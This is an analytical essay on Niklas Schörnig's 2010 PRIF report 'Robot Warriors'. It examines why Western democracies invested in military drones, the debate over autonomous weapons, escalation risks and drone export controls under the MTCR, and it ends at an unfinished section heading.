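# Niklas Schörnig's "Robot Warriors" (2010) and its warning about Western investment in military robots

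## Military drones and the debate about them before the report

Niklas Schörnig's *Robot Warriors* (2010), subtitled "Why the Western investment into military robots might backfire", is a study of military drones. Schörnig is a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), a German institute for research on war and peace, which published the study as its hundredth PRIF Report. He argued that Western democracies had special reasons to want drones but should still seek limits on them while they led the field. By then, the United States had been firing missiles from drones for most of a decade, and Germany was considering buying drones.

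### Drones, robots and the American fleet

A drone, or unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft without a crew, flown by a person at a distance or by its own software. The Pentagon's definition, given in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012), adds that the aircraft must have an engine and get its lift from the air, and that it may carry a lethal or nonlethal load. The definition excludes ballistic missiles, artillery shells and cruise missiles. Excluding cruise missiles is a little arbitrary, since they also fly without a crew, and it has caused trouble for people who want to write rules about drones.

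An armed drone is a drone that carries weapons. Writers around 2010 often called it a UCAV, for unmanned combat aerial vehicle. Some used the term only for aircraft designed for combat from the start, while others included the Predator, an American surveillance plane that got its missiles later. "Military robot" is the widest term and also covers unmanned vehicles on land and at sea. The most familiar ground robots dealt with roadside bombs in Iraq. American forces had almost none when that war began and thousands by 2010, according to John Canning and Gerhard Dabringer's 2010 chapter in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*.

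Much of the later argument concerns whether a person or a machine decides to shoot. With remote control, a person does. The pilot of a Predator over Afghanistan might sit in Nevada, but he or she watches the video and fires the missile. Weapon autonomy means that the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. A surveillance drone that takes off, flies its route and lands by itself is highly automated but has no weapon autonomy. Canning and Dabringer wrote that in 2010 most unmanned systems still had a human in control, especially of weapons. They nevertheless expected a push towards autonomy, partly to save money. Staff are usually the largest cost over a system's life, so armed forces wanted one operator to handle many machines.

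The American drone fleet grew very fast. In March 2010, John Tierney chaired a hearing that the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform published as *Rise of the Drones* (2011). He said that the Pentagon had owned 167 unmanned aircraft in 2002 (Canning and Dabringer give the same number for 2001) and now had over 7,000, and that in 2009 the Air Force had for the first time trained more drone pilots than fighter pilots. Dyke Weatherington, a Pentagon official at the same hearing, put the inventory at over 6,500 in *Acquisition of Department of Defense Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010). He also reported that yearly spending on developing and buying drones had risen from $1.7 billion in the 2006 budget year to over $4.2 billion in 2010.

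These totals can mislead because most of the aircraft are small surveillance planes. Of the 7,454 aircraft in the Congressional Research Service's inventory, 5,346 are Ravens, which a soldier launches by hand. Only three types, about three percent of the fleet, have precision strike among their tasks: 161 Predators, 54 Reapers and 26 of the Army's version of the Predator. So most of the fortyfold growth was in surveillance aircraft. Flight hours are a better guide to the larger drones because the Pentagon left the Ravens out of that count. Those hours more than tripled in four years, from 165,000 to a projected 550,000.

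Soldiers and officials usually explained the appeal of drones by saying that they suit "dirty, dull or dangerous" jobs. A dirty job might be looking for chemical or radioactive contamination. A dull one is circling over the same road all day, which a human crew cannot keep up for long. Dangerous jobs are those in which the enemy is likely to shoot the aircraft down. Many people also expected drones to be cheap, though the evidence for this was weaker. The Congressional Research Service quoted a warning from Congress's budget analysts that good sensors are expensive and that frequent crashes can cancel out the savings.

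Tierney said that at least 40 other countries were developing unmanned systems, including Iran, Russia and China, and that the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah had flown three Iranian surveillance drones in its 2006 war with Israel.

### Schörnig and the fear of casualties

Schörnig studied the arms industry before he turned to drones. He wrote his doctoral thesis on American defence industrial policy in the 1990s and has been a researcher at PRIF since 2005, according to his biography on the teaching site of the EUNPDC, a European network of disarmament institutes.

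Schörnig wrote about the "revolution in military affairs", an idea popular among American planners in the 1990s. They thought that stealth, precise weapons, better reconnaissance and computer networks would together change war so thoroughly that a force which had them could win quickly and from a safe distance. In a later lecture, *Revolution Military Affairs*, Schörnig (2014) listed a "zero casualties doctrine" among the hopes that went with this idea. He called the cruise missile its typical weapon in the 1990s and the armed drone the missile's successor. Congress had also set targets in line with this thinking. According to Schörnig, a third of aircraft were to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground vehicles by 2015, although the Congressional Research Service describes the first target more narrowly, as a third of the aircraft for strikes deep in enemy territory.

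Planners first imagined networked warfare for wars between states. By 2010, armed forces also saw it as a way to fight insurgents and hunt terrorists, as Schörnig and his co-author Müller observed in a passage that the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union quotes. The West was fighting wars of this kind, and in them the deaths of its own soldiers were a particular political problem.

Political scientists call the problem casualty aversion, the reluctance of a public or a government to accept deaths among its own soldiers. They expect it to be strongest in a war of choice, which the state does not have to fight to survive, such as a humanitarian intervention. People who believe their country is fighting for its survival will accept terrible losses, but in a distant intervention every death makes them ask why the troops are there, and the government could end the losses by bringing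 them home. In *Why do Western States Love (Military) Robots?*, a lecture from January 2013, Schörnig added three conditions from the literature. Aversion rises when the political parties disagree about the mission, when the soldiers are conscripts, and when there is no visible progress. He also said that a government facing this problem can let allies or local forces do the dangerous work, hire contractors, or send robots.

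In *The Vision of War without Casualties*, Schörnig and Alexander Lembcke (2006) studied weapon advertisements rather than opinion polls, which may have little to do with what governments buy. They examined 587 advertisements from fifteen volumes of the trade magazine *Jane's International Defence Review*, all placed by companies from Western-style democracies. They recorded whether each advertisement promised to protect soldiers, and used a multivariate analysis, which separates the effect of one factor from that of others, to control for the rival explanations prominent in the debate. One result, which Schörnig showed again in the 2013 lecture, estimates how much likelier an advertisement was to use the protection argument in each year from 1990 to 2003 than in 1989, the last year of the Cold War, other things being equal. They concluded that the argument was important in Western arms advertising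 and had become more common since the Cold War ended.

Advertisements are a clever source, because companies pay for them and have every reason to guess correctly what their customers want to hear. But they only show what sellers thought buyers wanted. The study cannot show that ministries bought different weapons as a result, or that voters would have turned against a war. It also compares every year with 1989, so its results depend heavily on that one year's advertisements. The examples are still telling, such as Boeing's 2002 promise that "aircrews will no longer have to be put at risk" in the most dangerous missions.

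Some American military writers argued that the public's horror of casualties was a myth, and that people would accept losses if their leaders agreed on the war and made the case for it. They may well be right about voters, but this weakens Schörnig's argument less than one might expect. A government that believes its voters will turn against it after the first deaths has the same motive to buy drones, even if that belief is wrong, and the advertisements are evidence that governments hold it.

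### The quarrel over killer robots

While Schörnig was studying what governments wanted from such weapons, philosophers and engineers were arguing about whether a machine should ever be allowed to decide to kill. In *Killer Robots*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. It does so deliberately and not through a malfunction, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. This would be a war crime if a human pilot did it, and Sparrow asked whom a court should try when a machine does.

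Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible, and rejected all three. He took a fully autonomous machine to be one that acts on its own ends and that nobody can quite predict. The more autonomous a machine is in this sense, the less fair it is to blame the people who built it or sent it out. Sparrow also could not see how anyone could hold the machine itself responsible. Yet just war theory, he argued, requires that somebody be answerable for the deaths a war causes. We owe at least that much to the people we kill, and without it prosecuting war crimes would become pointless. He concluded that using such a weapon is wrong, even if it shoots accurately.

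The argument does not apply to a Predator with a human crew, and Sparrow saw no new moral problem in a missile that merely steers itself to its target. The manager of a US Army robot programme firmly assured him that a human would approve any decision to use lethal force. Sparrow accepted that this would solve the problem for some time, but he doubted that it would last. Battles keep getting faster, waiting for human approval slows the machine down, and the pressures that lead armies to adopt robots also push them to let the robots fire without it.

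Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, based his argument on how badly people behave in war. His 2010 article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* relied heavily on a survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Surgeon General's office. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About a tenth admitted mistreating noncombatants, for instance by hitting them or needlessly wrecking their property. Arkin argued that a robot could do better because it has no life to protect and so can hold its fire when the situation is unclear. It would not act out of panic or revenge. It need not distort new information to fit expectations, as the crew of the USS *Vincennes* may have done before shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could also have better sensors than a person and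 combine their data faster, and it might even report crimes by the soldiers beside it.

Arkin expected robots to break the laws of war less often than people do, not to obey them perfectly. His laboratory was designing an "ethical governor", a software module that would check each attack against the rules before the weapon fired. The survey is good evidence that soldiers break these laws, but not that machines would break them less often. Arkin acknowledged that "daunting problems" remained, including getting a machine to tell fighters from civilians. Another was making clear who is responsible for what the machine does, the question Sparrow had raised.

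Canning, who worked for the US Navy, and Dabringer had more practical objections. They argued that complex software always has bugs when it is delivered, and that it would be hard to know when an ethics module was free of them. The Pentagon's lawyers also have to review new weapons before the forces may use them. Canning had talked to some of these lawyers and thought they were unlikely to approve a machine that selects and kills people by itself.

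Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, set out the most detailed doubts in an interview for Dabringer's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010). The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, and he argued that no robot had the senses or judgement to do so. Programmers could not even specify the distinction, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. The law also forbids attacks that would kill too many civilians for the military advantage they bring. Commanders judge this from experience, and Sharkey knew of no objective measure that a computer could use instead.

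He respected Arkin's motives but thought the governor would fail because even perfect rules are useless if the robot's sensors cannot identify the people in front of it. He granted that robots feel no anger, but noted that they feel no compassion either. He mentioned reports of troops who had taken off their helmets and let insurgents pass with a coffin, and he did not see how a programmer could foresee all such cases. He also worried that the promise of an ethical robot might quiet the opposition to killer robots long before anyone could build an ethical one. He would rather have spent the money on training soldiers better and holding them to account.

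Arkin and Sharkey bet a pint of beer on whether machines able to tell fighters from civilians would be in operation within twenty-five years. Arkin thought they would, and Sharkey thought that far too optimistic. Their disagreement was largely about a forecast, whereas Sparrow's objection would stand even if Arkin's forecast proved correct.

Sharkey did not object to robots that clear bombs, but the spread of armed robots now looked inevitable to him. He wanted governments at least to discuss a treaty, though he expected them to get stuck on definitions, such as whether a cruise missile is an unmanned system. No comprehensive treaty on unmanned weapons existed in 2010.

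### Germany considers a purchase

The German armed forces had flown unarmed reconnaissance drones for two decades when the government began to consider buying more capable ones in 2010. Schörnig responded with a short paper in German, number 5 of that year's *HSFK-Standpunkte*, a series published by PRIF (HSFK in German). According to *The Automation of War*, HSFK's English notice of the paper, Schörnig wrote that robots had proved reliable at reconnaissance and mine clearing, and that armed robots that would act against people on their own were becoming more likely. He also wrote that the United States led, but that China and Iran were making great efforts to expand their robot forces.

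Like the philosophers, Schörnig raised the question of responsibility. He also drew two worries from the study of states. One was a new arms race, in which rivals build up their forces in response to one another. The other was a lower "inhibition threshold", meaning that governments would need less reason to use force. *Robot Warriors* grew out of this short paper. When PRIF announced the longer report, it noted that the German government was also interested in acquiring armed drones.

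## What the report argued in 2010

*Robot Warriors* appeared in English in 2010. PRIF offered the PDF for free and charged ten euros for a printed copy. One library catalogue lists the online version at 32 pages, while booksellers list a 44-page print edition from March 2011. Schörnig described what military robots could do and how far they had spread, then argued for controlling them.

### From the boom to the call for limits

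Schörnig counted more than 45 states that had drones or were developing them, and interest was still growing. Like the American inventory, his count does not separate small surveillance planes from armed drones, so it is almost no help in estimating how many states could attack with drones.

Schörnig singled out two trends. Armed forces were putting weapons on their drones, and the drones were becoming more autonomous. When the crew of an unarmed drone spots a target, they must pass its position to an aircraft or an artillery battery, and the target may be gone before the strike arrives. The crew of an armed drone can fire at once, so Schörnig called arming a "force multiplier", a means of getting more out of the same forces. He described greater autonomy as a shift from piloting an aircraft remotely to supervising one that does more and more for itself. He was most worried about the ethics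 of combining the two trends in an armed machine that needs little human help.

Schörnig thought that Western states were especially drawn to military robots because a drone takes the place of a soldier who might die. Western publics were increasingly worried about losses in Iraq and Afghanistan. Drones helped to preserve the "conductibility" of a campaign, his term for a government's political ability to keep fighting.

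In his 2014 lecture, Schörnig used casualty figures to show how far expectations had shifted. During the Cold War, people expected a war to kill millions. About 200 allied soldiers died in the Gulf War of 1991, NATO lost nobody over Kosovo in 1999, and 138 Americans died in Iraq in 2003 before the end of major combat. The Iraq figure excludes the occupation, when most of the American deaths occurred, and it was the long wars that troubled Western voters in 2010. The British sociologist Martin Shaw had called this style of fighting "risk-transfer war" in 2005. One of its rules, according to Ethik und Militär's *Of Men and Machines* (2014), is to keep Western casualties as low as possible.

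Not everyone accepts that this is peculiar to the West. Mutschler (2016), in *On the Road to Liquid Warfare?*, disputed the idea that armies strike from a distance because democracies and their leaders fear casualties. His objection also matters for Schörnig's remedy, because if other governments want drones just as much for their own reasons, Western restraint would leave much of the demand in place.

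Schörnig then turned to the drawbacks. The CIA was carrying out more and more drone strikes in the border area between Pakistan and Afghanistan. He wrote that these had caused problems under international law and that experts disagreed considerably about them, which is a weaker claim than calling the strikes illegal. Many of the legal questions concern who is shooting and in whose country, so they would also arise if the CIA had used crewed jets. The use of drones matters mainly because sending pilots over Pakistan would have been a harder decision. To that extent, the legal objection depends on his claim that drones make force easier to use.

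He made that claim while warning about proliferation, the spread of drones to more owners. He thought this spread was destabilizing, and that one could easily imagine scenarios in which having drones "significantly lowers the inhibition threshold". His last concern, which Sparrow had already raised, was who is responsible if an automated drone "decides" to kill people without human intervention.

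Schörnig then turned to arms control, meaning agreed limits on having, transferring or using weapons. He doubted that it would happen, because the states that had pushed hardest for it in the past, such as Germany, were now "jumping on the drone bandwagon". In a 2013 lecture, *The German Perspective*, he said that Germany had leased three Israeli Heron 1 surveillance drones for Afghanistan in 2009, after showing interest in an unarmed version of the American Reaper. The Herons were a stopgap, since no European drone was ready for the field. Germany was not a drone power, and in the lecture Schörnig even asked whether it was a "technology laggard", but in 2010 he feared damage to its role as an advocate of limits.

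Schörnig ended by urging people to recognize the need for voluntary limits before the West's technological lead "melts away" and with it the power to "call the shots" in starting arms control. His abstract does not specify what the West should limit, a choice that would greatly affect which states bore the burden. A ban on arming drones would have deprived the United States of a weapon it used constantly, while Germany did not yet own any armed drones to give up. A limit on exports would have affected states that had drones to sell.

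### What "backfire" means

The title implies that investment in robots would hurt the investors. Schörnig's argument contains three such harms, and they need different evidence.

The most obvious way Western investment could backfire is that other people's drones might threaten Western forces or destabilize regions that the West wants to keep calm. Hezbollah's surveillance flights in 2006 had shown that non-state groups could use drones too. But this counts as backfiring only if Western investment helped to cause it, by setting an example, creating a market or spreading the technology. China and Iran were already expanding their robot forces in 2010, as HSFK noted, so it is hard to tell whether they would have built the same drones anyway.

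The West's own drones could also harm it, even if no other country had them. A government that can bomb without risking a pilot may enter conflicts it would otherwise have avoided, and then face retaliation, legal disputes or a commitment it cannot end. This causal link is much more direct, because a government's own weapons change its own decisions. Schörnig's abstract comes close to saying this. He connected drones with keeping Western campaigns going, and wrote of a lower threshold for anyone who owns them. The claim is plainer in his later work. The introduction to Koch and Schörnig's *Autonome Drohnen*, an article about just war theory, treats a clear drop in the threshold for military interventions as having already happened. In *Killer drones* (2012), Schörnig and Frank Sauer also developed a fuller theory of the connection between drones and democracy.

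The remaining harm is a loss of influence over the rules. When a state with a lead offers to give something up, others have reason to listen, but once they have caught up, they can set terms too. Spending on drones presumably prolongs the lead, so it is a little odd to blame the investment itself. The state loses influence because it uses its years of advantage to buy drones instead of negotiating, and loses credibility as an advocate of limits in the process.

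### A drone over a disputed island

An incident from 2013, after Schörnig's report, illustrates how a drone can lower the threshold for using force on both sides of a dispute. In September of that year, China sent a drone into airspace over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. The National Interest's *The Coming Drone Wars* reports that Japan sent up a crewed F-15 fighter and the drone turned away. Japan then announced that it would be more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed aircraft, and China answered that shooting down one of its drones would be an act of war.

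In a survey, the American security think tank CNAS (2017) asked about the three decisions that matter in such a case: whether to send an aircraft into a contested area, whether to shoot down someone else's, and whether to escalate after losing one's own. It is easier to send a drone than a crewed aircraft because no pilot can be killed or shown on television as a prisoner, and it is easier to shoot one down for the same reason. But the owner may be less inclined to retaliate for the loss of a machine.

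These effects work against each other, and the overall risk depends heavily on how likely the loss of an aircraft is to start a wider fight. Some invented numbers show this. Suppose that in a given month a government has a 10 percent chance of sending a crewed aircraft, the rival then has a 10 percent chance of shooting it down, and the loss has a 50 percent chance of starting a wider fight. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 200. With a drone, suppose the first two chances rise to 40 percent each and the last falls to 10 percent. The risk is then 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1, or about one in 60, more than three times as high. If the last chance falls to 2 percent instead, the risk is about one in 300, which is lower than with the crewed aircraft. In both drone cases, the rival shoots down an aircraft sixteen times as often as in the crewed case.

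So drones could cause many more shootings and fewer wars. Schörnig wrote of a lower threshold for force "involving these platforms", and frequent shootings would bear this out even if every government then calmed down. His claim that the spread of drones is destabilizing also requires some of the shootings to escalate. He evidently thought they could, as PRIF's announcement of the report mentions "potential escalation scenarios". China's warning also suggests that governments will not always ignore the loss of a drone. A state that wants to protect its drones has a reason to threaten retaliation, and it may find it hard to back down from a public threat.

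### Claims that events could confirm or refute

Schörnig was writing a warning, so he gave no probabilities and little guidance on how to judge whether it proved right. The table restates his main claims, with tests reconstructed for this report, so that they can be checked against later events.

| Claim in 2010 | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Drones will keep spreading, and more of them will carry weapons | Many more states and armed groups acquire armed drones | Ownership of armed drones stays within a small circle |
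| Arming and autonomy will merge | Forces use drones that select and attack targets without further human action | People continue to approve each attack |
| Drones tempt Western states in particular | Western democracies buy armed drones sooner than comparable states, chiefly for wars of choice | Autocracies and states fighting for survival are just as eager |
| Owning drones lowers the threshold for force | Governments attack with drones where they had refused to risk crews or troops | Drones only take over missions that crewed aircraft already flew |
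| Their spread is destabilizing | Drone incidents start or widen conflicts, or rivals build up drone forces against each other | States lose drones and let the matter drop |
| Automated killing leaves responsibility unclear | An automated drone kills unlawfully and nobody answers for it | Courts or commanders regularly hold someone to account |
| The Western lead will melt away | Other states build and export drones of similar quality | Western drones stay clearly ahead |
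| Without the lead, the West cannot start arms control | Western proposals fail because rivals no longer need to listen | Western states secure limits after rivals have caught up |

The abstract's only figure is the count of 45 states, and it gives no deadline. A lead that "melts away" might do so in five years or in forty, so a defender of the claim could always ask for more time. Schörnig also did not say how much lower a threshold must be to be "significantly" lower. That claim is the hardest to check because it concerns what a government would have done without drones. The best evidence would come from a government that had turned down a mission as too dangerous for its pilots and later flew it with drones, or from experiments in which people respond to the same crisis with either piloted aircraft or drones. Counting drone strikes would not be enough, since some of them replace strikes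 by jets.

### Would restraint have slowed anyone else?

Schörnig's remedy works only if limits accepted by the West would have held others back. There is some reason to think they would have. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement of 35 states founded in 1987, restricts exports of missiles and larger drones. Critics later wanted to remove drones from the regime because they thought it hampered sales too much. Schörnig's *Preserve Past Achievements!* warned against weakening it without a broader replacement, and noted that experts widely regard it as the main instrument for limiting the spread of drones. The critics' complaint is some evidence that the rules do reduce sales, at least by the states that follow them.

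Export limits may not stop buyers from getting weapons elsewhere. The Mitchell Institute (2020), which promotes American air power, argued that China was exploiting American adherence to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) for commercial and political gain. The institute clearly has an interest in selling American aircraft, but a RAND study also found that American export limits had left a gap in the market, above all in the Middle East, which China and Russia readily filled, according to SD Québec's *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales* (2018). CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* goes further and recommends the reverse of Schörnig's policy, a selective spread of American missiles and drones as "part of the solution".

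The technology also makes restraint harder. *Arms Control of Unmanned Weapons Systems*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, points out that most components of unmanned weapons come from civilian development. A government can refuse to export a Reaper drone, but it cannot easily keep cameras, small engines and navigation chips from everyone who might assemble them into a cruder weapon.

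This is strong evidence against the idea that the West could keep drones from others by declining to sell them, but weaker evidence against Schörnig, who wanted restraint as an opening for arms control. The United States limited some exports while it went on buying and using drones in large numbers, so its experience does not show how rivals would have responded if Washington had offered to limit its own fleet in return for limits on theirs. That offer might have failed too. Rivals who are behind can suspect that a treaty is meant to keep them there, and the leading state has the least reason to propose one. Schörnig's own account of casualty aversion explains why the West was least willing to bargain when its position was strongest, since he was asking governments to give up a weapon that saved their soldiers' lives. *Combat drones*, an opinion piece from the German broadcaster DW, takes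 the opposing view that democratic governments must do everything in their power to protect their soldiers.

### When a lower threshold might be welcome

Schörnig treated a lower threshold for going to war as a danger, which seems right for a dispute over an island but is less clear for a humanitarian intervention. If a foreign government could stop a militia from killing villagers but holds back for fear of losing a dozen soldiers, a weapon that removes this fear might save many lives. Kosovo in 1999, where NATO fought from the air and lost nobody in combat, is one example of governments intervening when they expected few losses. Fear of casualties can prevent a rescue as easily as an act of aggression, because it doesn't depend on whether the war is just.

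The objection is good, but drones help with only part of the job. They can destroy artillery or a convoy, but they cannot guard a camp, disarm fighters who are hiding among civilians or run a town afterwards. They therefore lower the threshold for bombing much more than for protecting people on the ground, and a government might choose bombing because it is cheap. Just war theory does not settle the question either, because the two versions Koch and Schörnig discussed differ on when, and under what restrictions, an armed force may use drones.

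Other checks on the use of force could take over where the fear of casualties weakens. Germany's parliament must approve armed deployments abroad, and Ethik und Militär's *Remote-Controlled Aerial Vehicles* (2014) argues that this control, together with the custom of seeking a broad majority, reliably keeps the use of drones legal and legitimate. This is a fair answer to the fear of a reckless minister, but a weaker one to Schörnig's warning, because members of parliament read the same casualty reports as ministers, and a mission that puts no German soldier at risk is easier to vote for.

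## Reception and first evidence, 2011 to 2018

*Robot Warriors* left little trace in later writing, and its clearest citation is by Schörnig himself. In a footnote to their 2012 article on killer drones, Sauer and Schörnig described the report as an "earlier and less systematic take" on why democracies want unmanned weapons. The article, published in the academic journal *Security Dialogue*, developed the argument much further, so later writers had little reason to go back to the report.

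### Who used the report

A year after "Robot Warriors", the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi published a study of drones, *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?* In it, Oudes and Zwijnenburg (2011) warned of an arms race and of a lower threshold for dangerous operations such as spying flights. They also thought that shooting down a drone could escalate a conflict. These concerns are very close to Schörnig's, but he does not appear in their bibliography.

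The resemblance may come from a shared circle of experts. Oudes and Zwijnenburg cited a 2010 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of specialists in robotics and ethics who want legal limits on such weapons. Sauer and Schörnig both belonged to ICRAC, and in their article they thank the participants in its Berlin workshop of September 2010. The same warnings were circulating in this small group, so their presence in the campaign paper is no evidence that Oudes and Zwijnenburg had read "Robot Warriors".

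In an article on drones and international law, Rolf Mützenich, then a deputy leader of the Social Democrats in the German parliament, and the law student David Bieger also cited Schörnig's other work but not the 2010 report. Mützenich and Bieger (2014) cited the 2012 article for the danger that human reactions will be too slow for future combat. For the fear of full autonomy, they cited *Keine Macht den Drohnen!* ("No power to the drones!"), a 2013 paper by Schörnig and Christian Weidlich.

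Yet Mützenich and Bieger came to nearly the same conclusion as Schörnig. They wrote that the United States and Israel could not keep their technological lead for good and needed to realise this. They also suggested using the lead in arms control. Because Russia was behind in armed drones, an offer to include these weapons in a revised treaty on conventional forces in Europe might bring it back to the negotiations it had abandoned in 2007. This bargain is more concrete than anything in Schörnig's abstract, though Mützenich and Bieger admitted that the political climate made success uncertain.

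The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the Greens' party foundation, opened *High-Tech-Kriege* (2013), its reader on high-tech warfare, with an essay by Schörnig. He welcomed the German debate about drones and asked whether the country needed them. The foundation also published a book of the same title, with chapters by Schörnig, Sauer and the physicist Jürgen Altmann, who called for limits on armed unmanned vehicles. German politicians and activists clearly knew Schörnig as an expert, but this does not show that the report influenced them.

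### The silver bullet and the boomerang

The 2012 article starts from the well-known political science finding that democracies have hardly ever fought each other since 1815. One explanation goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1795 that citizens who must fight and pay for a war will be very cautious about starting one. Optimists concluded that more democracy would reduce war.

Sauer and Schörnig read Kant more literally. Cautious citizens weigh a war's burdens against its benefits, and may well agree to it if the burdens become small enough. The same caution that keeps a democracy peaceful can therefore make it aggressive, especially towards non-democracies. Sauer and Schörnig call this an "antinomy", a term they borrowed from the political scientist Harald Müller for a principle that leads to opposite conclusions.

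They then argued that drones look like a "silver bullet" to democracies because they seem to save money, avoid casualties among a country's own troops and make it easier to respect the laws of war. Voters would rather see the money spent on something else, and a drone needs no life support and its pilot costs less to train. A drone can also circle for hours, wait until civilians have left and then strike with a small missile. It can fly lower without risking a pilot, whereas NATO pilots in the Kosovo war had to stay high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which made their bombing less accurate.

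Sauer and Schörnig argued that each of these benefits could turn into its opposite.

The savings may disappear because the leading countries pay for the research and others copy the result. China began with a handful of designs based on foreign drones, and by 2010 it could show about 25 models at arms fairs. Western forces also rushed immature drones into service, and those that crash, like the American drone lost in Iran in 2011, can reveal their technology. The running costs were also in doubt, since a single Predator or Reaper could need as many as 170 people to launch, fly and repair it and to study its pictures. That figure is harder to hold against drones without the equivalent for a crewed jet, and Sauer and Schörnig themselves said only that the question of costs was not yet settled.

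An enemy who cannot reach the pilot may instead attack civilians in the pilot's country, whom democracies value even more than their soldiers. Strikes that kill bystanders may also rally people behind the extremists and prolong the war. Governments will support missions that they would have refused if more of their own soldiers had been at risk. If rivals build robot forces against each other, a much bloodier war becomes more likely.

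The legal and moral advantage may not last either. Sauer and Schörnig drew on the philosopher Paul Kahn's argument that soldiers may kill each other because each puts the other at risk. A drone pilot in Nevada takes no such risk, and it is unclear whether the enemy may lawfully attack that pilot on the drive home. Like Sparrow, they expected competition to remove humans from the decision to fire, which would leave democracies with weapons whose mistakes nobody could fairly be punished for.

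Sauer and Schörnig's article makes a much better argument than a simple warning that military robots could lower the threshold for using force, because it explains why a government might buy them despite knowing the danger. The benefits come immediately and go to the politicians in office, while most of the drawbacks come later. Sauer and Schörnig deliberately did not examine particular purchases or wars. They showed how democracies could become more inclined to fight, but gave only scattered examples of this happening.

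Their main example was Libya. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that it did not need Congress to authorise the air campaign there, partly because no American ground troops were involved and so there was little risk of American casualties. This is strong evidence that low risk weakens a democratic check on war, but weaker evidence about drones. Crewed aircraft carried out most of the bombing, so the administration could have made almost the same argument without drones.

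### Do 24 democracies prove the point?

For evidence that democracies lead, Sauer and Schörnig counted the 34 countries that held medium or heavy drones in the 2011 edition of *The Military Balance*, a yearly survey of armed forces. They compared the list with Polity IV, an index that scores governments from −10 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic). Twenty-four of the 34, or 71 percent, scored at least 6, the usual minimum for a democracy.

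In his January 2013 lecture, Schörnig showed the whole list and repeated the count with the Economist Intelligence Unit's index, which no longer classed Lebanon and Turkey as democracies and left 22 democracies. This small change matters less than the share of democracies among all countries, which was a little over half at the time by Polity IV's classification. If democracy made no difference, about 19 of the 34 would have been democracies, so the thesis rests on a surplus of about five countries.

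Wealth could easily account for the surplus of five democracies, since all of it comes from the rich countries. Of the 34 countries, 17 were rich by the World Bank's standard, and all of these except Singapore were democracies. The other 17, which included Brazil, India, Egypt and Iran, were split between eight democracies and nine non-democracies.

Sauer and Schörnig anticipated this objection and replied that even the American defence budget has limits, so somebody has to choose drones over other weapons. The US Army did so in 2004, when it gave up the advanced Comanche helicopter and turned to slower, less sophisticated drones. This is a fair answer to the idea that technology spreads by itself, but not to the objection about wealth, because autocracies also have to choose how to spend their budgets.

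The list contains one better piece of evidence for them, which they did not use. It includes none of the Gulf monarchies, which were rich but undemocratic. If money were all that mattered, Saudi Arabia should have been listed with Belgium. But there are too few rich autocracies for a firm conclusion, and Russia, which Schörnig placed close behind the West in his lecture, is also missing. Most of the drones counted were for surveillance. According to Mützenich and Bieger, only the United States, Britain and Israel had used armed drones in military operations by 2014. All three are democracies, but they were also fighting far more than most countries, which would be enough to explain why they wanted a new weapon.

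### From disarmament to a code of conduct

By 2013, Schörnig had become more pessimistic about limiting military robots. He ended his lecture by calling disarmament "virtually impossible" and arms control very hard to achieve.

Schörnig gave several reasons. By the time the problems arrive, he said, the politicians are all "elder statesmen or dead". Canada and Australia, like Germany, had good records on arms control but now wanted drones. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to check a drone's capabilities when these depend on its software. Schörnig also doubted that campaigners could turn the public against drones by pointing to civilian deaths. Supporters would answer that drones are more precise, and voters would still have to weigh the lives of foreign civilians against those of their own soldiers.

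Schörnig proposed a code of conduct for the use of unmanned systems and more research into their costs and destabilizing effects. A code is much easier to agree on than a ban, since no state has to give up a weapon and outsiders can see much of what it covers. But it would do little about an arms race, because states could follow every rule on use while building as many drones as they liked.

In 2017 he was defending an existing rule, the MTCR's limits on drone exports. A drone belongs to the regime's Category I if it can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. According to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Uncrewed military systems*, members must then start from a "strong presumption of denial", whatever the buyer wants the drone for, though they may still sell it on rare occasions. Drones with the same range and a smaller load fall into Category II, where members have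 much more freedom, and the regime may not cover those with a shorter range at all.

These limits make sense for a missile that might carry a nuclear warhead, but they suit armed drones badly because a missile weighing about 50 kilograms can destroy a car. Mützenich and Bieger noted that many drones already in service fell outside the rules, and wanted to lower the limits to cover smaller armed ones.

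The American political scientist Michael Horowitz (2017) instead proposed exempting drones from the regime, so that members could concentrate on missiles for weapons of mass destruction. Many ordinary aeroplanes can also carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, but the regime exempts them because they have a crew. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* points out that, under the existing rule, close allies could buy American fighter jets and still have trouble getting American drones.

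Enforcement was also weak. The Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* states that the regime "contains no verification or enforcement requirements", and Clingendael's *The MTCR at 30* (2017) reports the criticism that violations are rarely punished. China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, all important missile producers, remained outside the regime and had few incentives to join.

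Schörnig wanted to keep drones in the regime, if only "for the time being", in the words of his subtitle. Horowitz was right that the line between a drone and a jet is arbitrary. But once governments have declared large drones to be ordinary exports, it is hard to see how they would treat them as exceptional again, and in 2017 nobody had a replacement rule ready. The dispute depends on whether the rule was only meant to stop missiles or had become a first, clumsy norm about drones. Schörnig was by then hoping for much less than in 2010, when he wanted the West to offer new limits of its own.

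### Do drones make people readier to use force?

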